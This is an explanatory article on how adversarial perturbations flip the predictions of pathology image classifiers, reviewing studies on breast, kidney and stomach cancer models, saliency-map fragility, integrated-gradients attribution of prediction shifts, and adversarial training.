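# Explaining how adversarial perturbations change the predictions of pathology classifiers

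## Pathology classifiers, adversarial perturbations and what an explanation must show

A pathology classifier is a computer model that takes an image of stained tissue and predicts whether a tumour is present, which subtype it is, or whether it carries a molecular abnormality that affects treatment (a biomarker). Many of these models are accurate on ordinary slides, but a change too small for a pathologist to notice can reverse a prediction. Researchers compute such changes, called adversarial perturbations, to find out how fragile a model is. The original and altered images look alike, so comparing them by eye does little to explain the reversal. An explanation therefore has to come from the model's internals or from experiments on its inputs.

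### From the slide to a prediction

To digitise a sample of a bowel tumour, a laboratory cuts a thin section of the tissue, stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink, and scans it. The resulting whole-slide image can hold billions of pixels, too many for a graphics processor to process at once. Software therefore cuts it into small squares called tiles, often tens of thousands of them. An encoder network turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the tile inside the model. A second, much smaller network pools the embeddings, often as a weighted average, into one list for the whole slide. A last layer then computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities.

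Training the pooling network is difficult because the label normally applies to the whole slide, and nobody has marked the tiles that justify it. The usual solution is multiple-instance learning, which adjusts the pooling until slide-level predictions match slide-level labels. *Deepath-MSI* describes a classifier of this type for microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect in some bowel cancers, built with 5,070 slides from seven cohorts. Its AUROC was 0.98, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen unstable tumour above a randomly chosen stable one 98% of the time. At a threshold set to catch 95% of unstable tumours, it correctly identified 92% of stable ones. However, *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025) points out that training can easily settle on a spurious correlation, because it has to search thousands of features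 across tens of thousands of tiles, of which only a few carry information about the label.

The encoder is now often a pathology foundation model, which its developers have trained on a very large slide collection, mostly without diagnostic labels, so that others can reuse its embeddings. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) reports that Virchow2 has about 632 million parameters and was trained on some 1.7 billion tiles from 3.1 million slides, while H-optimus-1 has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on several billion tiles. According to *Single GPU Task Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), groups typically leave such an encoder fixed and train only a pooling network for their own task. A weakness in the encoder can therefore pass to every classifier built on it.

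A foundation model adds a general-purpose description of tissue, but not an explanation. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies. They consider foundation models that also do the pooling even harder to inspect than ordinary multiple-instance models.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

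Write the original image as x, a long list of pixel values, and the change as δ, a list of the same length. The attacked image is

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the limit that the attacker accepts. If f(x) is the model's score for an image, the prediction shift is f(x′) − f(x). Logits are often the better unit for it, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. In a two-class model, a logit that falls from 6 to 4 takes the probability only from 99.8% to 98.2%.

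*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the three common measures of a perturbation's size. L0 is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change.

A tile of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. Changing each value by 2 gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of 2 and an L2 size of about 776, which hardly anyone would see. Turning three black pixels white gives nearly the same L2 size, 765, but an L∞ size of 255. Neither size measures whether a nucleus or a gland has changed.

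Attackers commonly use projected gradient descent to find a harmful δ within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as close to the strongest attack possible using gradients alone. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change would increase the model's error. The method moves each value slightly in that direction, brings the result back within the limit if it has gone over, and repeats. ("Descent" comes from ordinary training, where the error goes down.) Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, applied this method to H&E tiles under all three limits, and a pathologist read the attacked tiles about as well as the originals.

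### Heat maps, edited images and learned features

Several tools are meant to show what a prediction is based on. A saliency map is a heat map, computed from the gradient, of how sensitive the score is to each pixel. It is quick to compute but noisy, and Innani and colleagues warn that it often emphasises edges over tissue structure and varies with stain and scanner. Grad-CAM gives a coarser heat map because it uses the low-resolution maps from a network's late layers, which show where learned patterns occur. It weights each of these maps by its effect on the class score and adds them up.

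An attention map displays the weights that a slide model assigns to tiles when pooling them. Attention maps are popular partly because the model already computes these weights for every prediction. A high weight means the tile contributed a lot to the pooled embedding, but it doesn't show whether the tile pushed the score up or down. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) concludes that attention maps do not represent how the model reaches its predictions.

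A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that works on the embedding instead of the image. It rewrites the embedding as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single features will match things a pathologist can name, such as mucin or lymphocytes. Innani and colleagues list it among the techniques little used in pathology so far, and say only that it could "in principle" recover recognisable structures.

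A counterfactual image is a realistic edited image made to show what change would alter, or does alter, a prediction. That sounds a good deal like an adversarial example, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) in fact described the adversarial kind as "a counterfactual by a different name". Both can come from the same optimisation: find the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y),

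where d is the distance between the images, d′ is the distance between the model's output and the desired output y, and λ sets the trade-off.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are still different things. He imagines a classifier that is always right. It would still have counterfactuals, such as the smallest change that turns a handwritten 3 into a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified. The difference therefore lies in the true label of x′, which does not appear in the formula.

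### Four results of changing an image

Whether the tissue evidence for the label changed is one question, and whether the prediction changed is another. Crossing them gives four results.

| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue evidence changed | Meaningful shift: an editor replaces the tumour cells in a breast tile with normal ducts, and the tumour score falls. | Missed change: the editor makes the same replacement, and the tumour score stays high. |
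| Tissue evidence unchanged | Spurious shift: faint pixel noise leaves every cell in place, and the tumour score collapses. | Stable prediction: a second scan of the slide comes out slightly paler, and the score stays where it was. |

The division follows work by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), mainly on handwritten digits, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They define the true label through a "labelling oracle", an imagined judge who assigns every image its correct class or rejects it as unlabelable. Most research on attacks studies cases where the prediction changes but the oracle's label does not. The reverse failure, where the oracle's label changes but the prediction does not, gets less attention, although *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already presented it as the counterpart. A model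 that ignores its input never changes its prediction, so resistance to noise alone is weak evidence that a model classifies well.

Tramèr and colleagues also show that the evidence in an image can change even when δ is limited. They used a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range. They then altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. The model's answers matched people's on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. In effect, the guarantee had made the model keep answers that were no longer right. Attacks on tissue images can succeed within far smaller limits, where it is much safer to assume that the tissue evidence has survived, but someone should still check that assumption.

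Nearly any change to an image moves the score a little, so "changes" in the table needs a threshold or a comparison, for instance with random noise of the same size. An edit belongs in the "meaningful" cell only if the change in the evidence causes the change in the score. Covering a tumour with a black square removes the evidence, and the score may well fall, but the square itself could have caused the drop.

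### Why molecular labels are harder

A pathologist can serve as the oracle for tumour against normal tissue, because she can usually tell whether each of the two tiles contains tumour cells. She can't do the same for microsatellite instability, a build-up of mutations in short repeated stretches of DNA that occurs when the cell's mismatch-repair system fails. Laboratories detect it with DNA tests or with antibody stains for the repair proteins. *Deep Learning of Histopathological Features for the Prediction of Tumour Molecular Genetics* lists the features that tend to accompany it on tissue slides: lymphocytes within the tumour, mucin, and poor differentiation (cells that have lost their resemblance to the tissue they came from). None of these features determines the label for a given patient.

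H&E slides do carry information about microsatellite instability. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology* (Kanani, Salot and Nagda, 2026) found 82 studies of models that predict it from these slides, and the 51 with usable figures had a median AUROC of 0.895. But no one reading a slide can say with certainty which visual evidence is right, or therefore be certain that a model has used the wrong evidence.

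The problem gets worse with edited images. Suppose an experimenter removes the lymphocytes from a tile of an unstable tumour and the instability score falls. No laboratory test can establish whether the true label changed, because the edited tile no longer depicts a tumour whose DNA could be tested. Freiesleben's definitions include such inputs, which have no true label because experts disagree or because the input is unrealistic. Faint pixel noise is easier to judge. Changing a file after the scan cannot change the tumour's DNA, so the original label still applies as long as the visible tissue is the same.

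The original labels also have weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* notes that the antibody stain and the DNA test sometimes disagree for biological reasons, in which case a mismatch with the model is not necessarily the model's error. An unfamiliar feature is not necessarily spurious either. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* reports a model that mostly classified patches of mucin-producing breast tumours as negative for hormone receptors, although such tumours are mostly positive. This looks like a mistake, and the paper suggests sparse training data as one cause. It also warns that people tend to "see" and describe only the features they already know, so a real discovery would at first look like a mistake too.

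### What an explanation of a shift has to supply

An explanation can satisfy a pathologist and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They write about language software, but the distinction applies fairly easily to images. They argue that people should not be asked to judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users perform better with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with the highlights, even though these would be unrelated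 to the model's computation.

Innani and colleagues give an example from pathology. A heat map highlights cribriform glands, the sieve-like glands typical of high-grade prostate cancer. Any pathologist would find this explanation plausible, but if covering the glands leaves the prediction unchanged, the model was using something else. A heat map may also highlight the edge of the slide because the model does rely on it, in which case the explanation is faithful and the model is at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and they prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and kinds of input.

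An explanation of a prediction shift must show what changed, whether that change caused the shift, and whether it is relevant to the label. In an attack, subtracting the original image x from the perturbed image x′ gives the exact change, but nobody can use a grid of 150,528 small numbers as a description. A useful description identifies something an experimenter could alter separately, such as nuclei, stain colour, traces left in the images by a hospital's equipment, or a feature in the embedding.

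Establishing why a prediction changed requires an experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool removes lymphocytes from a tile and the instability logit falls by 3, but the tool also makes the tile slightly pinker. An experimenter then restores the original colour without restoring the lymphocytes, and the logit rises by 2.5. If the two effects add, which they may not in a neural network, most of the shift came from the colour. A pathologist who only compared the tiles would probably have attributed the shift to the lymphocytes, because the literature links them to the label.

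Judging whether a change is relevant to the label requires knowledge of pathology, and no experiment on the model can settle it. The pinker colour came from the editing tool and is unrelated to the tumour's DNA repair, so that part of the shift is spurious. The remaining half a logit is meaningful if one accepts infiltrating lymphocytes as evidence of instability, which is supported by a statistical association across many tumours.

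## A breast tumour classifier whose attacked images look unchanged to a pathologist

In 2021, Foote and colleagues at the University of Warwick published what they believed to be the first systematic study of adversarial attacks on pathology models. They trained a network to detect whether tiles of breast tissue contained tumour cells, and confirmed that it passed the checks developers normally run. They then reversed its predictions by altering the images in ways that left the tissue looking the same.

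### The classifier and the attacks

The tiles came from PanNuke, a collection of H&E tiles from 19 tissue sites with labels for more than 200,000 individual nuclei. Foote and colleagues used only the breast tiles, to keep differences between organs from affecting the results. They called a tile positive if it held five or more tumour cells and negative if it held none, which gave 2,035 tiles, 1,157 positive and 878 negative. They left out tiles with one to four tumour cells, so the model was given no borderline cases. Each tile shows a square of tissue 56 micrometres across, roughly the width of a human hair.

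The model was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The group trained it further on two thirds of the tiles and tested it on the remaining third. They then rotated the thirds, and ran the whole procedure five times. Mean accuracy was 0.89 and mean AUROC 0.96, with little variation between runs.

The attacks used projected gradient descent with full access to the network. All of them succeeded even when no pixel value could change by more than 0.5, which Foote and colleagues describe as the smallest change that can alter a pixel value. Image files usually store whole numbers, so saving the tile either rounds a change of 0.5 up to 1 or removes it. Changing only 20% of the pixels was also enough to fool the model consistently.

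Those attacks computed a separate perturbation for each tile. The group also looked for a single universal pattern that would work on any tumour tile, adjusting it after each training tile to increase the model's error. The pattern changed the model's prediction for 619 of the 702 tumour tiles used to build it (88%) and for 319 of 376 new ones that the model had classified correctly (85%). The small drop suggests that the pattern exploits something general in the network. It also can't depend on where the cells lie in a given tile, because the same pattern is added to every tile. The group built and tested it only on tumour tiles, so the result shows that it can cause missed tumours but not whether it can cause false alarms.

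Foote and colleagues also plotted the features from the network's second-last layer with UMAP, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions while trying to keep similar lists together. Attacked tumour tiles landed nearer to real non-tumour tiles than to the tumour tiles, and one tile's path showed it crossing over during the attack. The team takes this as evidence that the attack fooled the network rather than simply swamping it with noise. That seems a little generous, since the last layer computes the label from these features, and a tile whose label had flipped could hardly have stayed where it was.

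### What a reading of 20 tiles can establish

For the blinded reading, the group picked 20 tumour tiles that the model had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. One pathologist, who did not know the labels, judged the original and attacked versions by the same five-cell rule. Each image appeared twice to reduce the effect of the pathologist's inconsistency.

| | Originals recognised as tumour | Attacked versions recognised as tumour |
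|---|---|---|
| Pathologist, first set | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Pathologist, second set | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Model (by selection) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The pathologist classified 18 of the 20 attacked tiles correctly, which is enough to rule out a collapse like the model's. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the pathologist's true recognition rate on such tiles runs from about 68% to 99%, so a fall from 90% to 75% could have gone unnoticed. The second set helps little because it repeats the same 20 tiles. Changes in opposite directions on individual tiles could also have cancelled out in the totals.

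The choice of tiles is a bigger limitation. All 20 contained tumour, so a reader who answered "tumour" every time would have scored 20 out of 20 throughout. The reading did not cover attacks that make the classifier label a normal tile as tumour. It also did not test whether the changes were strictly invisible, because the pathologist labelled tiles rather than picking the altered one from a pair.

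Whether a prediction shift is spurious depends on whether the correct label has changed. A pixel change of half an intensity level leaves every nucleus in place, and the pathologist's reading, though small, showed no sign that the diagnosis had changed, so it seems safe to call these shifts spurious.

### Saliency maps before and after the attack

On unaltered tiles, the saliency maps highlighted tumour cells, which suggested that the network had learned sensible features. Yet adversarial perturbations easily changed its predictions. Foote and colleagues conclude that a convincing map is not enough to show that a model's features are robust, and that this model also relied on non-robust features, which are patterns that help prediction but that a tiny change to the image can disrupt.

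After an attack, the maps highlighted different areas. When the model missed a tumour, the highlighted areas lay away from the tumour cells. When it classified a normal tile as tumour, they lay on ordinary cells, and the group suggests that the model now identified these as tumour. The inference about normal tiles is much harder to support than the one about missed tumours.

A saliency map shows the gradient at one image, which is x for the first map and x′ for the second. Neither map contains δ, the change the attacker made. Comparing the maps shows where the network's sensitivity differs between the two images, although the tumour cells, and so the evidence in the tissue, are the same in both. The comparison does not show which pixel changes lowered the score.

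Suppose the model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, whatever the image. An attacker can flip the prediction by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The saliency maps for the original and attacked images will still be identical, so comparing them can't explain why the prediction changed.

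The map can also be blank at a pixel that caused the entire change in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. Moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero.

### Whether a map depends on the trained model

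A separate doubt is whether the maps of unaltered tiles depend on what the classifier learned. Tumour nuclei are often large, dark and sharply outlined, so a method that only traced edges would also highlight many of them.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The parameter-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working back towards the image, and redraws the map at each stage. If the map stays the same even after all the learned weights are replaced, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. The second test trains another network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

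Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network and so gives crisper pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For some other methods, visual inspection and correlation gave different results. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a reference image and the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the group had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the correlation between the old and new maps, counting plus and minus signs, had dropped to zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomisation.

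Foote and colleagues did not report comparing their gradient-based maps with the same maps from an untrained ResNet-18. Maps of this kind generally pass that test, but only the comparison could have shown how much of the overlap with tumour cells came from training.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's result depends on the task. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained and an untrained network may both be sensitive to the digit because there is nothing else in the picture, so the similarity of their maps is weak evidence against the method. They therefore paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the untrained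 network's map highlighted both pictures. A breast tile packed with tumour cells has much the same weakness as the digit, so a tile with tumour cells next to a cluster of lymphocytes would make a better test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept the randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check but object to using it to rank methods. A map of pure noise scores very well because it differs each time it is generated. Randomisation also leaves part of a network's behaviour intact, especially in the ResNet family, whose skip connections carry signals around some layers unchanged. When they randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should stay similar too. They also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and found that guided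 backpropagation located the influential regions better than plain gradients did.

Researchers still use randomisation checks in that limited role. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that, in 100 photographs, the regions its method selected for a trained network overlapped by only 4% with those it selected for a fully randomised one. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), by contrast, a method called SplitLRP ranked the pixels almost identically before and after a network's last three layers were randomised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, because an uninformative method can pass them.

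### Maps that move while the prediction stays

An attacker can also target the saliency map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small perturbations that change the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label. In one example, the network still classified a photograph as a trailer truck, but the highlighted region moved to a cloud above it. Across 512 ImageNet photographs, random noise of 8 brightness levels reduced the average overlap among the 1,000 most salient pixels to less than 30%. Deliberate attacks were far more effective. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes a later attack by Dombrowski and colleagues that can make the map match any target picture.

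The reason is the curvature of the score. For a small δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. H is zero for the weighted-sum model above, so its map never changes. In a deep network H can be large, and the pixel changes that most alter the map are not necessarily the ones that most alter the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the directions of these two kinds of change on 1,000 small photographs and found them roughly perpendicular.

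They caution that the saliency method still measures the sensitivity at each image correctly, and that the two measurements differ because the network behaves differently at those two points. For the breast tiles, a change in the saliency map is therefore weak evidence about the flipped label, since the map and the label can each change without the other.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that comparing maps by exact pixel matches penalises a one-pixel shift as heavily as a jump across the image. When they added random noise to ImageNet photographs, the overlap for plain gradients was 38% by exact match but 79% when they also accepted pixels within a window reaching three pixels to either side. At the resolution of the breast tiles, three pixels is 0.75 micrometres, much less than the width of a nucleus, so the looser count seems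 right for pathology. In a survey, 70% of responses favoured the looser measure, though that group included people who preferred the map of the perturbed image. The looser count would not make the maps in the breast study match, because the highlighted areas reportedly left the tumour cells altogether.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, go further and argue that saliency maps should only have to agree when the model gives both images a similar logit. Otherwise, the comparison doesn't distinguish a fragile saliency method from a fragile model. When they ranked saliency methods using generated images that met this condition, the order was the same for accurate and inaccurate networks. An older measure ranked guided backpropagation third for an accurate chest X-ray network and last for a poor one. Under their definition, a successfully attacked tile and its original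 would normally not count as similar, so their saliency maps would not have to match.

### Attribution along the line between two images

One problem with comparing two maps is that each describes a single point. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes that for ordinary networks, a meaningful map requires combining gradients from many points near the image. For an attack, an obvious choice is the points on the straight line from the original tile to the attacked one.

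Let f be the tumour logit minus the non-tumour logit, so that a positive value means the model predicts tumour. Every image on the line has the form x + tδ, where t runs from 0 (the original) to 1 (the attacked tile). As t increases, pixel i changes at the constant rate δᵢ. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate

d/dt f(x + tδ) = Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + tδ).

Adding up this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 must give the total change in the score, so

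f(x′) − f(x) = Σᵢ δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + tδ) dt.

Each term is the change in one pixel value multiplied by the average gradient for that pixel along the line. This is the integrated-gradients formula of Sundararajan and colleagues, who call the exactness of the sum "completeness". Completeness requires only that f be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as standard networks are. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient calculations, and anyone can check the approximation by comparing the sum with the measured prediction shift.

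Sundararajan and colleagues normally start from a black image to represent the absence of any object. This makes little sense for a tissue slide, because bare glass scans as white. Starting from the original tile avoids the problem, and every intermediate image looks like the original and adversarial tiles. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) also links an adversarial image to its original, but it starts from the adversarial image and follows a gradient path instead of a straight line. On a straight line, swapping the start and end would only reverse the sign of each contribution.

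Here is an invented model with three pixels:

f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂x₃.

The original image (1, 0, 1) has a score of 3, so the prediction is tumour. The attack adds δ = (0, 2, 1), which gives the attacked image (1, 2, 2). Its score is 3 − 4 = −1, so the score shifts by −4 and the prediction flips. The gradient is (3, −x₃, −x₂). Along the line, x₂ = 2t and x₃ = 1 + t, so the average gradient is −1.5 for pixel 2 and −1 for pixel 3.

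| Pixel | Change | Gradient at original | Gradient at attacked image | Average gradient on the line | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | | | | −4 |

Pixel 2 caused three quarters of the shift, but comparing the two saliency maps would draw attention to pixels 1 and 3 instead. Pixel 1 is the brightest in both maps, but it contributed nothing because it didn't change. Pixel 3's saliency changes the most, from 0 to 2, which would suggest that the model's attention had shifted there. Multiplying the pixel changes by the gradient at the original image is also inaccurate, since it predicts a shift of −2, half the true one.

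The total is exact, but how it divides between the pixels depends on the path. If pixel 2 changes first and pixel 3 second, each contributes −2. In the opposite order, pixel 3 contributes nothing and pixel 2 contributes −4. The two pixels act through their product, so the model alone does not determine how to share the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. This is a good reason to choose it, though they concede that preferring its results to those of a method that averages over many paths is "somewhat subjective".

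### From pixels to nuclei and stroma

A real tile has 150,528 pixel values. If an attack lowers f by 10 and the contributions are of similar size, each is about −0.00007, and no single one means anything. The complete list sums to the change in f, but a pathologist would learn about as little from it as from the perturbation itself.

The map of contributions may not add much to a saliency map. Suppose an attack moves every pixel value by the full limit ε, down where the gradient is positive and up where it is negative. If no gradient changes sign along the line between the original and attacked images, each pixel's contribution is −ε times the average size of its gradient. The map is then a saliency map averaged along the line and multiplied by a constant. Its values sum exactly to the prediction shift, but it looks as noisy as a saliency map.

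Because contributions add, an experimenter can sum them over larger regions and the totals remain exact. PanNuke suits this because its labels divide nuclei into tumour, other epithelial, inflammatory, connective-tissue and dead cells. Only the stroma (the supporting tissue between the tumour cells) would need to be outlined separately. Foote and colleagues did not sum contributions by region. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shift of −10 divides into −7 from tumour nuclei, −1 from other nuclei and −2 from stroma and everything else. If tumour nuclei cover a quarter of the tile, they would contribute about −2.5 if the perturbation acted equally everywhere, so −7 is far more than their area would predict. Positive and negative contributions within a region can cancel, so it would be better to report them separately.

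Either result would show where the perturbation acted, in terms a pathologist could use, but wouldn't make the shift meaningful. A contribution of −7 from tumour nuclei means that noise over those nuclei lowered the score, although their size, shape and number stayed the same. Grouping by region also can't identify which property mattered, because a faint colour shift and a fine texture could occupy the same pixels.

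An experimenter can check the grouping by adding the perturbation to one region at a time. In the three-pixel model, changing pixel 2 alone lowers the score by 2, changing pixel 3 alone does nothing, and changing both lowers it by 4. The extra 2 comes from changing the pixels together, and the straight-line sum splits it evenly between them. If noise on the nuclei and noise on the stroma interact like this in a real tile, their separate totals depend partly on how the method divides the joint effect, and only the region-by-region experiment would reveal the interaction.

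## Kidney and stomach cancer subtyping: heat maps and feature plots under attack

The breast study tested attacks on one small network, one tile at a time. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers that diagnose whole patients, compared two kinds of network, and measured how strong the noise had to be before a person noticed it. One network resisted much better than the other, and the group examined gradients, plots of the embeddings and Grad-CAM heat maps to find out why.

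### Two networks of equal accuracy

The main task was to sort kidney cancers into clear cell, papillary and chromophobe subtypes. The group trained on slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, and tested on 249 patients from Aachen. The harder task was to tell intestinal from diffuse stomach cancer, with 191 training patients from the same collection and 249 test patients from Bern. The group used a simpler pipeline than multiple-instance learning, in which they took 100 random tiles from each slide, gave each tile the slide's label for training, and averaged the tile predictions.

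One network was a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network from the same family as the breast classifier. It passes small filters across the image and builds up its description from local detail. The other was a vision transformer, which cuts the tile into square patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. On unaltered slides the two did about equally well. The ResNet-50 had AUROCs of 0.960 for kidney and 0.782 for stomach, and the transformer had 0.958 and 0.768.

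The two networks performed differently under projected gradient descent. The table gives their kidney AUROCs as the perturbation limit ε rises, and includes versions of both networks that the group trained on attacked images.

| Kidney network | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
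| ResNet, trained on attacks | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, trained on attacks | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

On stomach cancer, the ordinary ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.380, 0.029 and finally 0.000. An AUROC of zero means the network ranked every pair of patients with different subtypes the wrong way round. A network that had lost the relevant information would score about 0.5. To reverse every ranking, the attacker has to know the correct answers and alter the tiles to push the predictions away from them, so the zero measures the attacker's control over the output rather than how little the network had learned.

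The group tried five other attacks on 450 kidney tiles. The fast gradient sign method takes a single gradient step, FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and Square changes random square patches, using only the model's output scores. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines several attacks and succeeds if any of them works. AdvDrop removes fine detail instead of adding noise.

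The transformer was more robust than the ResNet under nearly all of these attacks, but the abstract's "orders of magnitude more robust" overstates the gap. At ε = 0.0015, projected gradient descent flipped the predictions for 50% of the ResNet's tiles and 14% of the transformer's. The ResNet had already reached 14% at ε = 0.00025, so the transformer withstood about six times as much noise. At ε = 0.1 the two models were nearly equal, with 64% of tiles flipped for the ResNet and 61% for the transformer.

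### How strong the noise must be before someone sees it

To measure when the noise becomes visible, the group attacked three kidney tiles at 50 strengths between 0 and 0.5. One doctor, blinded to the attack, marked whether each image had detectable noise. A logistic curve fitted to the answers gave a detection threshold of 0.19 for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on the transformer. These thresholds are about 127 and 87 times the strength of the strongest main attack, 0.0015.

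Both thresholds are rough because they come from one doctor's judgments of three tiles. Such a threshold normally marks the strength at which the doctor notices noise half the time, so some weaker noise would be visible too. If the 50 strengths were evenly spaced, the weakest above zero was about 0.01, and the doctor never judged a tile with noise in the range of the main attacks. Still, even if the thresholds were ten times too high, those attacks would be outside the visible range.

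The main attacks may be too weak to survive in an ordinary image file. If ε is a fraction of the full brightness range, as is usual, 0.0015 is about 0.38 of one intensity level out of 255, so saving the tile would round every value back to the original. A real attacker would therefore have to interfere inside the software, after it loads the image. Such small perturbations are convenient for explaining predictions because the shifts they cause are clearly spurious, as they were for the breast tiles. This is much less clear near ε = 0.1, and the doctor was judging the noise there, not the cancer subtype.

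Asking a reader to compare two images is a more demanding test of visibility. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues showed two radiologists 270 pairs of chest X-rays and asked which image in each pair had been altered. After practising on 150 labelled pairs, the radiologists picked correctly in 63 and 121 cases, where guessing would give about 135. Zhang and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the alterations are hard to spot, but 63 is far too low to be chance. Unless that radiologist could decline to answer, they more likely saw the difference but mistook the original for the altered image.

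### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images and teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. This raised the kidney ResNet's AUROC under the strongest attack from 0.429 to 0.932 and lowered it by 0.006 on unaltered slides. The stomach ResNet's AUROC on unaltered slides fell further, from 0.782 to 0.754. Under the three attack strengths it scored 0.731, 0.679 and 0.595, lower than the kidney ResNet, but its gains were larger because the ordinary version's AUROC had fallen so far under attack. Dual batch normalisation, a variant that normalises clean and attacked images separately, brought no further benefit.

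Because the comparison is between the same network with and without the treatment, over five training runs each, the causal conclusion is fairly secure: training on these attacks makes a network more resistant to them. The results also weaken the paper's advice that pathology should rely on transformers. Under all three strengths, the adversarially trained kidney ResNet beat both transformers. (On stomach cancer the trained transformer did better under the strongest attack, 0.657 against 0.595.)

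Adversarial training did not protect the ResNet against every attack. AdvDrop changed the model's predictions for 56% to 69% of tiles before the training, depending on the setting, and for 69% to 76% afterwards. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues therefore warn that the defence requires knowing which attack to expect.

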